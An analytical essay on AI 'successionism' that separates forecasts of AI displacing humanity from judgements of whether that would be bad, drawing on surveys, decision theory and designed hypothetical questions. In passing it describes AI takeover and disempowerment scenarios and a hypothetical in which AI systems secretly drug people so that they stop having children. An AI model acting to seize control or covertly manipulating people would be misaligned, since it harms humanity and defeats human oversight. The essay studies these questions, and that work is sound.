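# Separating forecasts of AI displacing humans from judgements of whether it would be bad

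## The two questions inside a disagreement about AI replacing humans

When people argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will replace humans, they are often arguing about two things, a forecast of how likely an outcome is and a valuation of how good or bad it would be. Most of the public argument is about forecasts, such as when AI systems will outstrip people and whether anyone could control them. The valuation mostly goes unspoken because most people assume that everyone would hate to see machines replace humans, though some people would not. Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk disagreed with his view that humans should let digital minds take over.

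Ruth and Karl would both vote against a law to slow AI down. Ruth thinks AI will remain a tool and that machines running the world is science fiction. Karl expects AI systems to be running the world within thirty years and does not mind. A campaigner for the law shows them both good evidence that AI is improving quickly and that engineers control it badly. This might persuade Ruth. She would hate to see humans displaced, so if the evidence makes her think that more likely, she has a reason to change her vote. Karl accepts the evidence too, but even if it raised his forecast from 70 per cent to 99, he would vote the same way, because a higher probability of something he does not think bad gives him no more reason to prevent it.

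Facts could still matter to Karl. Perhaps he is relaxed only because he pictures the successors as wise and happy, and would be appalled to learn that they would feel nothing. But that fact is about what the successors would be like, so no argument about whether they are coming will address it. The campaigner will not know to raise it until somebody finds out that Karl's position differs from Ruth's.

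Real people rarely separate the forecast from the judgement as neatly as Ruth and Karl do. In 2014 Musk posted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was "unfortunately" becoming more probable. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then stops running.) The post contains both a forecast and a judgement that the outcome would be bad. *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis in Arena, sets it beside Musk's update of April 2025, which makes much the same forecast without the regret. In October 2026 Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took this to mean that Musk is ready for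 machines to replace humans. They may be right, but Musk doesn't say in the post whether any humans are still around in the future he is praising, or whether he would pick that future over one that humans run.

### Displacement, extinction, disempowerment, successionism and handover

Part of the trouble is that people use several words for AI taking over, and someone can dread what one word describes but not mind what another describes.

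**AI displacement** means that AI systems replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, whether or not humans survive. The term covers both a world in which billions of people live comfortably while AI systems make every major decision and a world with AI systems and no people. Somebody who says that displacement "would be fine" may be picturing the first world, and would be horrified by the second.

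**Extinction** is narrower. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. It can happen without displacement. Suppose terrorists use AI to help design a pandemic that kills everyone, and a few weeks later the power stations fail and the computers stop. Nothing has replaced humanity. Karl is happy for machines to inherit the Earth, but he could think this as great a tragedy as Ruth does, because no working machines are left to inherit it. Asking him how bad it would be if AI caused human extinction would therefore not reveal what is unusual about his view, unless we also told him what came afterwards.

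In **human disempowerment**, people survive but permanently lose the ability to steer their collective future. A country that lets an AI system set its interest rates, but can take the power back next year, has not permanently lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that delegation does not amount to disempowerment while humans keep real decision rights and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity "to set and reset goals", and a disempowered humanity can no longer reset them.

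Humans could be disempowered without any dramatic event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. Once AI systems can do the work, make the decisions and provide companionship, that need disappears, along with the pressure on institutions to look after people. The paper adds that the process could plausibly end in extinction, since keeping humans flourishing takes a lot of resources. This is a forecast, but it can affect judgements of how bad disempowerment would be, because a respondent who accepts it may be judging the extinction they expect to follow.

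The same muddle affects **p(doom)**, the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe, an outcome that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Two people could both say 10 per cent and be worried about different events. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that people in San Francisco use p(doom) for the probability of extinction, and that many put it at 10 per cent or higher. Sienicki and Sienicki's existential outcomes also include permanent disempowerment and a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover.

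**Successionism** is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, even if humans die out. It is a value judgement and implies no forecast. A philosopher who gives AI a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever replacing humans, but would be content if it did, is a successionist, though she would sound like a sceptic in any debate about risk. Samuel's definition is narrower, because her successionists also think it wrong to hold the machines back and believe that humans should actively help bring them about. Plenty of people might accept the outcome without doing anything to bring it about.

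**Handover** means that humans survive and deliberately give lasting control of their future to AI. Teslo's example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who has written that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned (that it reliably shared their values), he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Someone can want this because they expect it to be good for humans, and still consistently reject successionism. The result may still be disempowerment if people can never take control back, but they will have chosen it, unlike people displaced by slow economic pressure.

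People could carry out a handover to AI while sincerely insisting that humans are in charge, which makes it hard to say who favours handover and how deliberate the choice must be to count. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to seize power if the systems tried. They hand off decisions when AI systems in practice make the important choices, even if a human still signs them. In one of the draft's examples, superintelligent systems formally obey a human committee but negotiate a complex treaty with China's AI by themselves, and the committee has learned that objecting only wastes time. One reader of the draft doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt clearly like handing off trust. Another asked about a president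 who personally makes every decision, but bases them on briefings written by an AI.

Mixing up these terms affects real disputes. In October 2026 Alexander published an open letter challenging the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that a superintelligent AI would want to kill everyone. The disagreement with Pinker was about a forecast. But Alexander also wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave", and readers tried to infer his valuation from this. Torres describes one commentator who concluded that Alexander preferred human disempowerment by way of an AI utopia, while Torres concluded that he favours human extinction. Alexander's sentence does not establish which of these very different outcomes he wants, if either.

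### People who expect displacement and do not mind

Karl is worth discussing because some real people resemble him. The best-documented examples come from "Worthy Successor", a symposium Samuel attended at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organiser, an AI market researcher called Dan Faggella, wanted to discuss building an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came. Faggella told the audience that humanity carries a flame of consciousness, perhaps the rarest thing in the universe, and asked whether humans should step aside if AI could carry it further. The audience applauded loudly.

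Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it was okay if humans did not survive at all. He reasoned that developers had trained the AIs on human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." This is a clear value judgement, but it may depend on the reason he gave. Nobody seems to have asked him whether he would feel the same about an AI that had learned nothing from humans.

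The other guests' views were more mixed. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI, and accepted that only a select group would make it through. Some guests wanted to enhance humanity and keep a version of it going. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should stay a tool, and Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. So attendance is poor evidence of what someone values, and agreement with Faggella's slogan is not much better. For an earlier event of the same name, in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, he defined a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would be glad to let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself", according to a press report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. That definition is about who controls the future,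 so a guest could accept it and still expect humans to exist.

Teslo wrote in November 2026 that, after living in San Francisco for three weeks, she had already heard people call the disappearance of all humans acceptable, so long as a better successor followed. She also describes an employee of a big AI lab who expects humanity to be permanently disempowered under an AI that he hopes will be benevolent. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome, but could see no other once superintelligence arrives, and that it was much better than everybody dying. He could easily be mistaken for Karl, because he expects displacement, sounds calm about it and helps build the technology. But he does mind, and his calm seems to come from believing that nobody can stop it.

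Davis herself endorses something closer to Karl's view. In *The Silicon Man* she declines to predict how AI will develop, and asks her readers to suppose that aliens arrive in 10,000 years and find only a superintelligent AI, or a swarm of them, where humanity used to be. She thinks human life could still have had a meaning, because building such minds might have been the point of the species. She concedes that the most tenuous part of her case is the requirement that the AI be good. Calling human life meaningful is also a weaker claim than calling its end welcome, so even here Davis does not quite say how she would rank that future against one with people in it.

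These anecdotes show that people like Karl exist, but not how many there are. Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view", while Teslo thinks it does not seem popular or common and says that most of the people she meets want humanity to survive. Neither of them counted how many people hold the view. Samuel was reporting from an event meant to attract people interested in the idea, on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and Teslo was relaying conversations. The view is probably rare outside these circles, since most Americans disliked the idea of an AI-run future in a November 2026 poll that Teslo (2026) discusses in *Building an unpopular world*.

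Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one observer's informal guess, and it does not measure how many would accept extinction. Even an individual's position can be hard to establish. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has rejected the idea that he or his company supports handover, but Williams thinks his writings suggest otherwise. People may also support handover without liking it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls it deeply unwanted, but he knows of no less doomed plan for a world with superintelligent AI, so the only other option is not to build such AI. Someone who shared his forecast, and thought nobody could prevent that AI from being built, might support handover while wishing for almost anything else.

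### Torres's objection to the word "successionism"

In October 2026 Torres, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complained that journalists who write about successionism miss most of the people they should worry about. A successionist in the usual sense wants humans to build new, autonomous AI systems that take humanity's place. According to Torres, many others in Silicon Valley reject that idea but still want our biological species to give way to posthuman versions of themselves, with minds merged with machines or uploaded to computers. Samuel did notice such people at the symposium, but the objection is still serious for anyone writing a questionnaire. Someone who hopes to merge with machines can truthfully say no when asked whether AI should replace humanity, and the researcher will then put her in the same category as Brad Carson. To avoid this, the researcher has to specify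 in the question who the successors are and how they descend from us, if they do.

Torres separates the "replacement view", on which posthumans should take over from humans, from the "coexistence view", on which the two should live side by side. Torres thinks coexistence is totally implausible, because posthumans would have no use for a species that consumes resources and contributes nothing. That may be right, but it is a forecast, and it doesn't make someone who holds the coexistence view a supporter of replacement. If Amodei hopes that enhanced and unenhanced people will live together, and Torres is right that they would not, then Amodei has made a bad prediction, but that doesn't tell us what he would think of a world without ordinary humans.

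### Ways of finding out

A conditional question tells the respondent to suppose that an outcome has happened and asks only how good or bad it would be. With enough stipulations, the facts the respondent must take as given, the respondent's forecast should no longer affect the answer. A survey can instead measure likelihood and badness with separate questions. In a double-crux exercise, two people who disagree look for a claim on which they hold opposite views, and where either of them would change their mind about the dispute if they changed their mind about the claim. If the claim is about what matters rather than what will happen, they have found a difference in values. Researchers can also use a list experiment, which estimates how common an opinion is without any individual revealing it. This is useful for views that people would rather not admit to, such as the one Samuel's hosts knew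 was taboo.

Researchers have hardly tried these techniques on people who favour AI successors. Much of the evidence comes from studies of how the public judges human extinction, from moral dilemmas, and from structured disagreements about AI risk among people who mostly find extinction horrifying. A technique works only if its result changes what we know about how good or bad a person thinks replacement would be. A question that Ruth and Karl would answer the same way fails this test, however carefully it is worded.

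## Why a risk estimate or policy position does not show what a person values

Ruth and Karl gave the same answer to a question about slowing AI down, although one dreads displacement and the other does not mind it. Any answer about policy combines a forecast with a value judgement, so people with very different combinations of the two can give the same answer. Answers that look like pure forecasts are not much easier to interpret, because researchers often describe the outcome in words that imply it is good or bad.

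The usual way to combine a forecast with a judgement of how bad the outcome would be is to calculate the **expected loss**, which is the outcome's probability multiplied by its badness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, keeps likelihood and severity apart because an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough.

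Suppose Nadia gives AI displacement a 1 per cent chance and counts it as a loss of 100, while Owen gives it a 50 per cent chance and counts it as a loss of 2. Both then have an expected loss of 1 (0.01 × 100 and 0.5 × 2). The government proposes a slowdown that would rule out displacement but cause each of them a loss of 5 through delayed medicines and lost income. Both reject it, because that is five times the expected loss it would prevent. If the slowdown caused a loss of 0.5 instead, both would accept it. Their positions would match whatever loss the slowdown caused, even though Nadia thinks displacement would be fifty times worse than Owen does.

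New evidence about the likelihood of displacement could change Nadia's position but not Owen's. If research persuaded Nadia that displacement was as likely as Owen believes, her expected loss would rise to 50 and she would back the slowdown. Even if Owen became certain of displacement, his expected loss would reach only 2, still too low for him to back the slowdown.

Real people do not do this arithmetic, and experiments on public attitudes to extinction suggest that their priorities do not follow it. But the example makes it easier to infer values from votes than it would be in practice, because Nadia and Owen are perfectly consistent and agree about what the policy would achieve.

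Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked a large sample of AI researchers which rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About a third chose a slower rate than the current one, and slightly more chose a faster one, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The two surveys asked different questions, so they are only loosely comparable. But even a real shift towards caution would not show that researchers had come to care more about keeping humans in charge, because they may just have come to think AI is more likely to displace humans.

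Whether someone supports a policy also depends on whether they think it would work. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, points out that a researcher may think an extremely bad outcome is very likely and still not support safety research, because they think the situation is hopeless.

Asking how "concerned" people are does not show what they value either. In the 2023 survey, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In one scenario, which came close to displacement, powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals and leave people with less say over what happens. It ranked tenth for extreme concern, far behind the spread of false information. Respondents may have thought it unlikely, or not so terrible. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these explanations apart using their results.

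### Why watching more choices does not settle it

One vote is thin evidence, and even a longer record of choices is not enough to tell Nadia from Owen if the choices are bets, which have no effect on whether displacement happens. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and Baccelli (2019) gives a clear account of it in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. A *state* is a way the world might turn out, such as displacement or no displacement. *Utility* is a number for how good something is for the person choosing. It is state-dependent when the same thing is worth more in one state than in another, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain.

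A person who maximises expected utility scores an option by taking each state, multiplying its probability by the utility of what the option would deliver there, and adding up the results. Now multiply one state's probability by any positive number k, and divide all the utilities in that state by k:

(k × probability) × (utility ÷ k) = probability × utility

The product has not changed, so neither has the score of any option. We can make the same change in every state, with a different k for each. If the new probabilities do not add up to 1, we can divide each by their total. This changes every option's score in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. A person with these different beliefs and different values would therefore make the same choice every time.

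Owen's probability of displacement is 50 times Nadia's (50 per cent against 1 per cent), but the loss he assigns to it is one-fiftieth of hers (2 against 100), so the expected loss is the same. His probability of no displacement is lower, at 50 per cent against her 99 per cent. To offset this, he would have to care 1.98 times as much as Nadia about everything he won or lost in a world that humans still run. He would then accept and refuse exactly the same bets as she does.

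Baccelli illustrates the problem with an example about two currencies, following a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. In the example, a person is indifferent between winning a euro if some event happens and winning a euro if it doesn't, so she seems to give the event a probability of one half. But a euro will be worth a dollar if the event happens and fifty cents if it doesn't, so she is also indifferent between winning a dollar if it happens and winning fifty cents if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her will conclude that her probability is one third. The problem is acute for bets on AI, because money could be useless in a world that AI runs. Someone who thinks displacement quite likely may still refuse to bet on it for that reason.

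Bets also don't show whether a person thinks displacement would be bad. If displacement happens, Nadia suffers the loss of 100 whether or not she has won money, so that loss cannot affect which bet she prefers. Karl could place all the same bets without minding displacement at all.

### Choices that change the odds

Choices can reveal more about people's values when people can influence whether displacement happens, as they could by supporting a slowdown. Suppose a modest safety law would lower the probability of displacement by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 to Nadia and 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 to Owen. If the law's drawbacks amount to 0.1 for each of them, she votes for it and he votes against it.

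But suppose each thinks the law would halve the risk. Nadia then expects it to cut the risk by half a percentage point, and Owen expects it to cut the risk by 25 points. Each expects a gain of 0.5, so they vote alike again. We can therefore tell them apart by their votes only if we know how much each expects the law to achieve, which is another forecast we would have to ask them for.

Baccelli proves that influence of this kind can be enough to identify a person's beliefs, but his assumptions fit this subject badly. He assumes that exerting the influence has no downside for the person, or the same downside however they use it, whereas much of the argument about a slowdown is about its downsides. He also assumes that how good a state is does not depend on which option the person chose. He sees no clear way to interpret such a dependence, but there is an obvious one here, since someone might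 accept an AI-run future if people had chosen to hand over control and hate the same future if it came about through neglect.

Baccelli also shows that some rival theories of choice allow an observer to identify beliefs even when the person has no influence. He concludes that an observer still cannot identify beliefs from bets if the person maximises expected utility.

### What a direct question adds

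Nadia and Owen would still give different answers if somebody asked them how likely displacement is and, separately, how bad it would be. In a draft paper, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, the philosopher Edward Elliott argues that several accounts of someone's beliefs and values can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

Researchers who insist on inferring beliefs from choices alone do not accept such direct answers as data. Baccelli quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau, who takes the opposite view that only "unsubstantiated verbal reports" reveal a person's true probability. These reports are unsubstantiated because anyone who relies on them has to assume that respondents are honest, that they are all picturing the same outcome, and that they can judge how bad it would be without being influenced by how likely it is. Respondents also need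 to use the same scale. Nadia's 100 and Owen's 2 are comparable only because both of them rate the loss from the slowdown as 5.

Reported forecasts can also be unreliable. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys, Katja Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001 per cent would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. She may well be right about AI researchers, but anyone who calculated badness by dividing a person's expected loss by their stated probability could get an answer nearly a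 million times too large or too small because of how the question was worded.

### Outcome labels that contain a judgement

AI Impacts' longest-running question about risk looks like a request for a forecast. AI researchers first assume that there will be machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the question calls "high-level machine intelligence". They then divide 100 per cent between five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

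It is unclear how Karl should answer. He thinks a world of wise machines and no people would be fine, so he might put that outcome near the top of the scale and give "extremely bad" 0 per cent. Or he might notice that the question is about the impact on humanity and lists extinction as extremely bad, and enter his probability of extinction. His answer would not show which way he had read the question. Ruth might also enter 0 per cent, because she does not believe that machines will ever take over.

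From 2022, the survey also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one randomly chosen version of this question. The 2022 survey ran from June to August and reached 738 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October and reached 2,778 researchers from six venues. The table combines figures from the preprint and the published paper.

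| Outcome in the question | 2022: respondents, median, mean | 2023: respondents, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | – | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

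The newer wording is better for our purposes because Karl can forecast extinction without deciding whether he would regret it. Respondents must still make some judgement about what counts as "severe", since a person who welcomes a handover might not count a comfortable loss of control as severe. The wording also groups people who expect everyone to die with people who expect everyone to live under machines. AI Impacts says it chose the broader category to capture scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", and that it does not know how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

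Grace and colleagues noticed that the answers to the two kinds of question were close, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or severe disempowerment. The medians support this, but in 2023 the mean for the "extremely bad" category was 9 per cent, compared with 14 to 19 per cent for the descriptive questions. Perhaps some respondents expected a disempowerment that, given their values, they would not call extremely bad.

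Another possible explanation is that the wording of a question affects people's estimates. The question about losing control of AI covers only one way AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so its probability should be no higher than that of the general question. Yet its median was twice as high in both years. Respondents answered both the "extremely bad" question and one of the descriptive ones, so comparing each person's two answers would be more informative than comparing averages. Even that would not be conclusive, because someone who gave disempowerment 20 per cent and "extremely bad" 5 per cent might just have been inconsistent.

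These figures are now out of date. The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the last of those surveys took place less than a year after ChatGPT launched. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and they do not seem to have been published since.

More recent surveys have used both wordings with very different groups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes respondents who were roughly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the descriptive question for an audience at Harvard University, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. The gap from AI Impacts' 16.2 per cent is not surprising, because the audience had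 chosen to come and the organisers had added a qualification about AI development continuing "unimpeded". The gap does not show that people at Harvard would object to losing control to AI more strongly than AI researchers would.

### Existential risk as lost potential

Definitions of existential risk can hide the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known definition covers adverse outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An AI system built by humans originates on Earth, and if it is intelligent enough to replace humanity, it may well count as intelligent life. So the definition doesn't settle whether human extinction followed by a flourishing machine civilisation would be an existential catastrophe. That depends on whether the machines' achievements would fulfil the potential of Earth-originating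 life, and to decide that we need to know what is worth achieving.

Karl, who puts the chance of displacement at 70 per cent, could therefore truthfully report a p(doom) of zero. Ruth could report 2 per cent because she puts the chance of displacement at 2 per cent and thinks it would destroy everything worth having. Anyone comparing their p(doom) figures would think Ruth expects AI to have a greater effect than Karl does.

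A researcher can keep value judgements out of a forecast by defining the outcome in terms an observer could check, such as how many humans are alive in 2100. That definition works for extinction, but it leaves out a future in which billions of people live comfortably and decide nothing. To include that future without judging it, the definition would have to specify who makes which decisions and whether people could regain control of them. Respondents could then estimate how likely that future is and say separately whether humanity's potential would have been lost.

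### When one answer changes the other

Even if researchers ask the two questions separately and word them neutrally, a respondent's answer to one may still affect their answer to the other. **Desirability bias** is the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it to happen. It would push Karl's forecast up and Ruth's down. A severity effect occurs when how bad an outcome would be changes the probability that people give it. If Ruth gives a higher number because displacement would be terrible and she does not want to be caught underestimating it, the two influences on her forecast may partly cancel out. AI Impacts could not detect either bias from its questions, because it did not separately ask respondents how much they would mind each outcome.

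A forecast can also influence a person's values. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who expect AI to displace humans are under pressure to approve of it. He attributes this partly to the discomfort of conflicting beliefs. Many people keep building AI even though they know the arguments that it could be disastrous and want to think of themselves as good. Others dread a future with nothing of value in it, or feel sad that machines will make human achievements obsolete. People also want to be on the winning side, and centuries of experience have taught them that technology usually makes life better.

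A person can relieve this discomfort by lowering their forecast of the risk. Or they can keep the forecast and change the valuation, by deciding that the machines are humanity's children and ought to inherit the world. Kulveit considers successionism a less common response, but expects it to spread because it lets AI developers see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. He thinks the pressure is strongest on people close to the development of powerful AI, which would fit with where Samuel and Teslo met successionists.

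Kulveit is arguing about what might make successionism spread. He quotes successionists to illustrate the argument, but offers no measurements of anyone's views before and after their forecasts changed. One commenter objected that he was psychologising his opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write a very similar essay about belief in AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about what he called the "doom memeplex". The objection is a good one if the essay is supposed to show that successionism is false. Kulveit believes it is false, but says he is mostly explaining why it might spread whether or not it is true.

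His argument implies that some people who now call displacement acceptable would stop doing so if they came to believe it was avoidable. Researchers could test this by telling one randomly chosen group that displacement is nearly certain and another that governments could easily prevent it, then asking both groups how bad displacement would be. We should not expect everyone to react the same way. The lab employee whom Teslo met thought permanent disempowerment was unavoidable but still did not prefer it.

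### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Experts may disagree about AI risk because of differences in knowledge rather than values. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many sceptics do not know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people and surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated how well they knew certain concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

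Their answers fell into two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that people might not be able to control. Those who held the tool view tended to know less about AI safety. Only 21 per cent of the sample knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of those who knew less about it.

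Field's explanation is plausible for some experts, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field gave each participant a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article, and could not show that the warnings changed anyone's mind. That result is only weak evidence against his explanation, because the texts were short and only 87 participants got past that stage. AI Impacts' data also give his explanation little support. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction or severe disempowerment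 a median probability of 5 per cent, the same as the whole sample.

Field also found that experts' preferences about when to build artificial general intelligence were strongly correlated with how seriously they took the risk. We would expect this if people who think AI is dangerous want to delay it, but also if desirability bias leads people who want AI soon to convince themselves that it is safe.

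None of Field's nine statements asked whether it would be bad for AI to replace humans. The closest was that some AIs, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Fifty-seven per cent agreed, and Field reports that this belief had little correlation with the others. Someone can agree that an AI's welfare matters without wanting AI to take humanity's place. Ruth would agree with another of the statements, that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", because she thinks AI will remain a tool. Karl might agree too, even if he could define instrumental convergence, because he doesn't consider displacement a catastrophe.

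## Hypotheticals that fix the outcome and ask whether it would be bad

Suppose a researcher asks Ruth and Karl, "Would it be bad if AI replaced humanity?" Ruth says yes, picturing robots hunting down survivors. Karl says no, picturing people who grow old in comfort while wise machines take over from them. They might feel the same way about both scenarios, but the researcher couldn't tell that from their answers. A good conditional question specifies the scenario, so that people who give different answers are at least judging the same thing.

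### Building the question

The researcher first states the outcome as settled, so that people have nothing to forecast. The question might begin "It is the year 2200, and AI systems run the Earth" rather than "If AI were to take over", which prompts people to wonder whether it will. The researcher also has to leave out words like "threat", "catastrophe" and "progress", because they reveal which answer the researcher expects.

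Respondents then need to know the details that could affect their answer, including whether the humans died out, whether they suffered and whether they agreed to be displaced. They also need to know whether the AIs are conscious, meaning that they have experiences, and whether they carry on human culture or take no interest in it. Some respondents will also care whether humans gave up control they could have kept.

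When a hypothetical compares a world of AIs with a world of humans, giving both the same population keeps size from affecting the answer. Torres cites estimates that the universe could one day hold at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. Someone who judges outcomes by total happiness, and imagines AIs on that scale, will prefer them to a few billion humans on one planet, but she might be just as pleased with 10<sup>58</sup> humans.

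The researcher then names the alternative, since nobody can say how bad an outcome is without knowing what they would get instead. Only after all this does the researcher ask for a valuation, and for nothing else. Whether the outcome is likely, and whether governments should prevent it, are separate questions. The result might look like this:

> It is the year 2200, and no humans are alive. Over the past century people freely chose to have fewer children, and in the end none. Nobody died early, and the last humans lived contented lives. They knew they could have kept control of the planet. Ten billion AI systems now run the Earth. They are conscious and happy, they treat each other well, and they preserve and add to human science, music and literature. In a different 2200, ten billion equally happy humans run the Earth and use AI as a tool. How good is the AI world compared with the human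 one?

Respondents answer on a scale from −10 (far worse) through 0 (equally good) to 10 (far better).

### Changing one feature at a time

A single answer isn't enough to establish why somebody thinks an outcome is good or bad, so the researcher changes one feature, keeps the rest the same and asks again. The table gives seven versions, with scores for Karl, Ruth and a third person, Ines. Ines thinks an outcome is bad only if it harms somebody, and that people who never come into existence are not harmed. The scores are invented, because no researcher seems to have put a series like this to people who favour AI successors.

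| Question | How the AI world differs from question 1 | Karl | Ruth | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No difference | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | There are no AIs, only plants and animals | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| 3 | The AIs behave the same way but feel nothing | −9 | −8 | 0 |
| 4 | The AIs know nothing of human culture | −1 | −9 | 0 |
| 5 | AI systems secretly drugged people so that they stopped wanting children | −4 | −10 | −6 |
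| 6 | People kept having children and live in comfort, but freely gave AI permanent control | 1 | −7 | −1 |
| 7 | Humans could not have kept control, whatever they did | 0 | −8 | 0 |

Karl and Ines give the same answer to question 1. Both find the outcome acceptable, so both count as successionists under the definition. But Ines finds an Earth with no AIs equally acceptable, so her answer doesn't depend on the AIs. Karl thinks that world would be a disaster, as would one in which the AIs felt nothing. Good evidence that machines cannot be conscious would therefore turn him against replacement but leave Ines's view unchanged. Karl's 0 doesn't show that he wants companies to build successors now, because he may doubt that anything they know how to build would be conscious.

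Ruth's scores barely change. She dislikes the AI world whatever the AIs are like, and her −7 on question 6 shows that she wants humans in charge as well as alive. Somebody who gave −8 to question 1 and 2 to question 6 would be content with a handover but appalled by extinction. Ruth's scores are so near the bottom of the scale that she has little room to rate one version worse than another, so they don't show whether she cares about the welfare of AIs. The researcher can check this by asking her to choose between the worlds in questions 1 and 3.

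On question 5 Karl's score falls to −4, although the world of 2200 is the same as in question 1. He objects to what the AIs did to people, which does not show that he thinks less of the resulting world. He could rate the century of decline and the world that followed it separately.

Question 4 is for people like the researcher at Samuel's symposium, who was relaxed about extinction because developers had trained the AIs on human text. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* gives a philosophical version of this thought, in which human-like lives that continue after our deaths would be a "collective afterlife" and could make our own lives more meaningful. Anyone who holds this view should score question 4 well below question 1. A high score on question 1 would then be weak evidence that they are impartial between humans and machines, because they want something of ours to last.

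Question 7 changes only the past. A respondent who scores it higher than question 1 may have scored question 1 low because he blames people for giving up when they had a choice. Or he may have accepted an outcome he thinks nobody could prevent, as Kulveit suggests many people do. The lab employee whom Teslo met would probably sound calm about question 7, but asking him question 1 would show whether he approves.

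It is hard to decide whether to ask the same people all seven questions. A researcher can infer a person's reasons from her full set of answers, but by the third question she will have noticed what is being varied, and may adjust her scores to look consistent. Giving each version to a different random group avoids this, but the researcher then learns only about averages.

### The least convenient possible world

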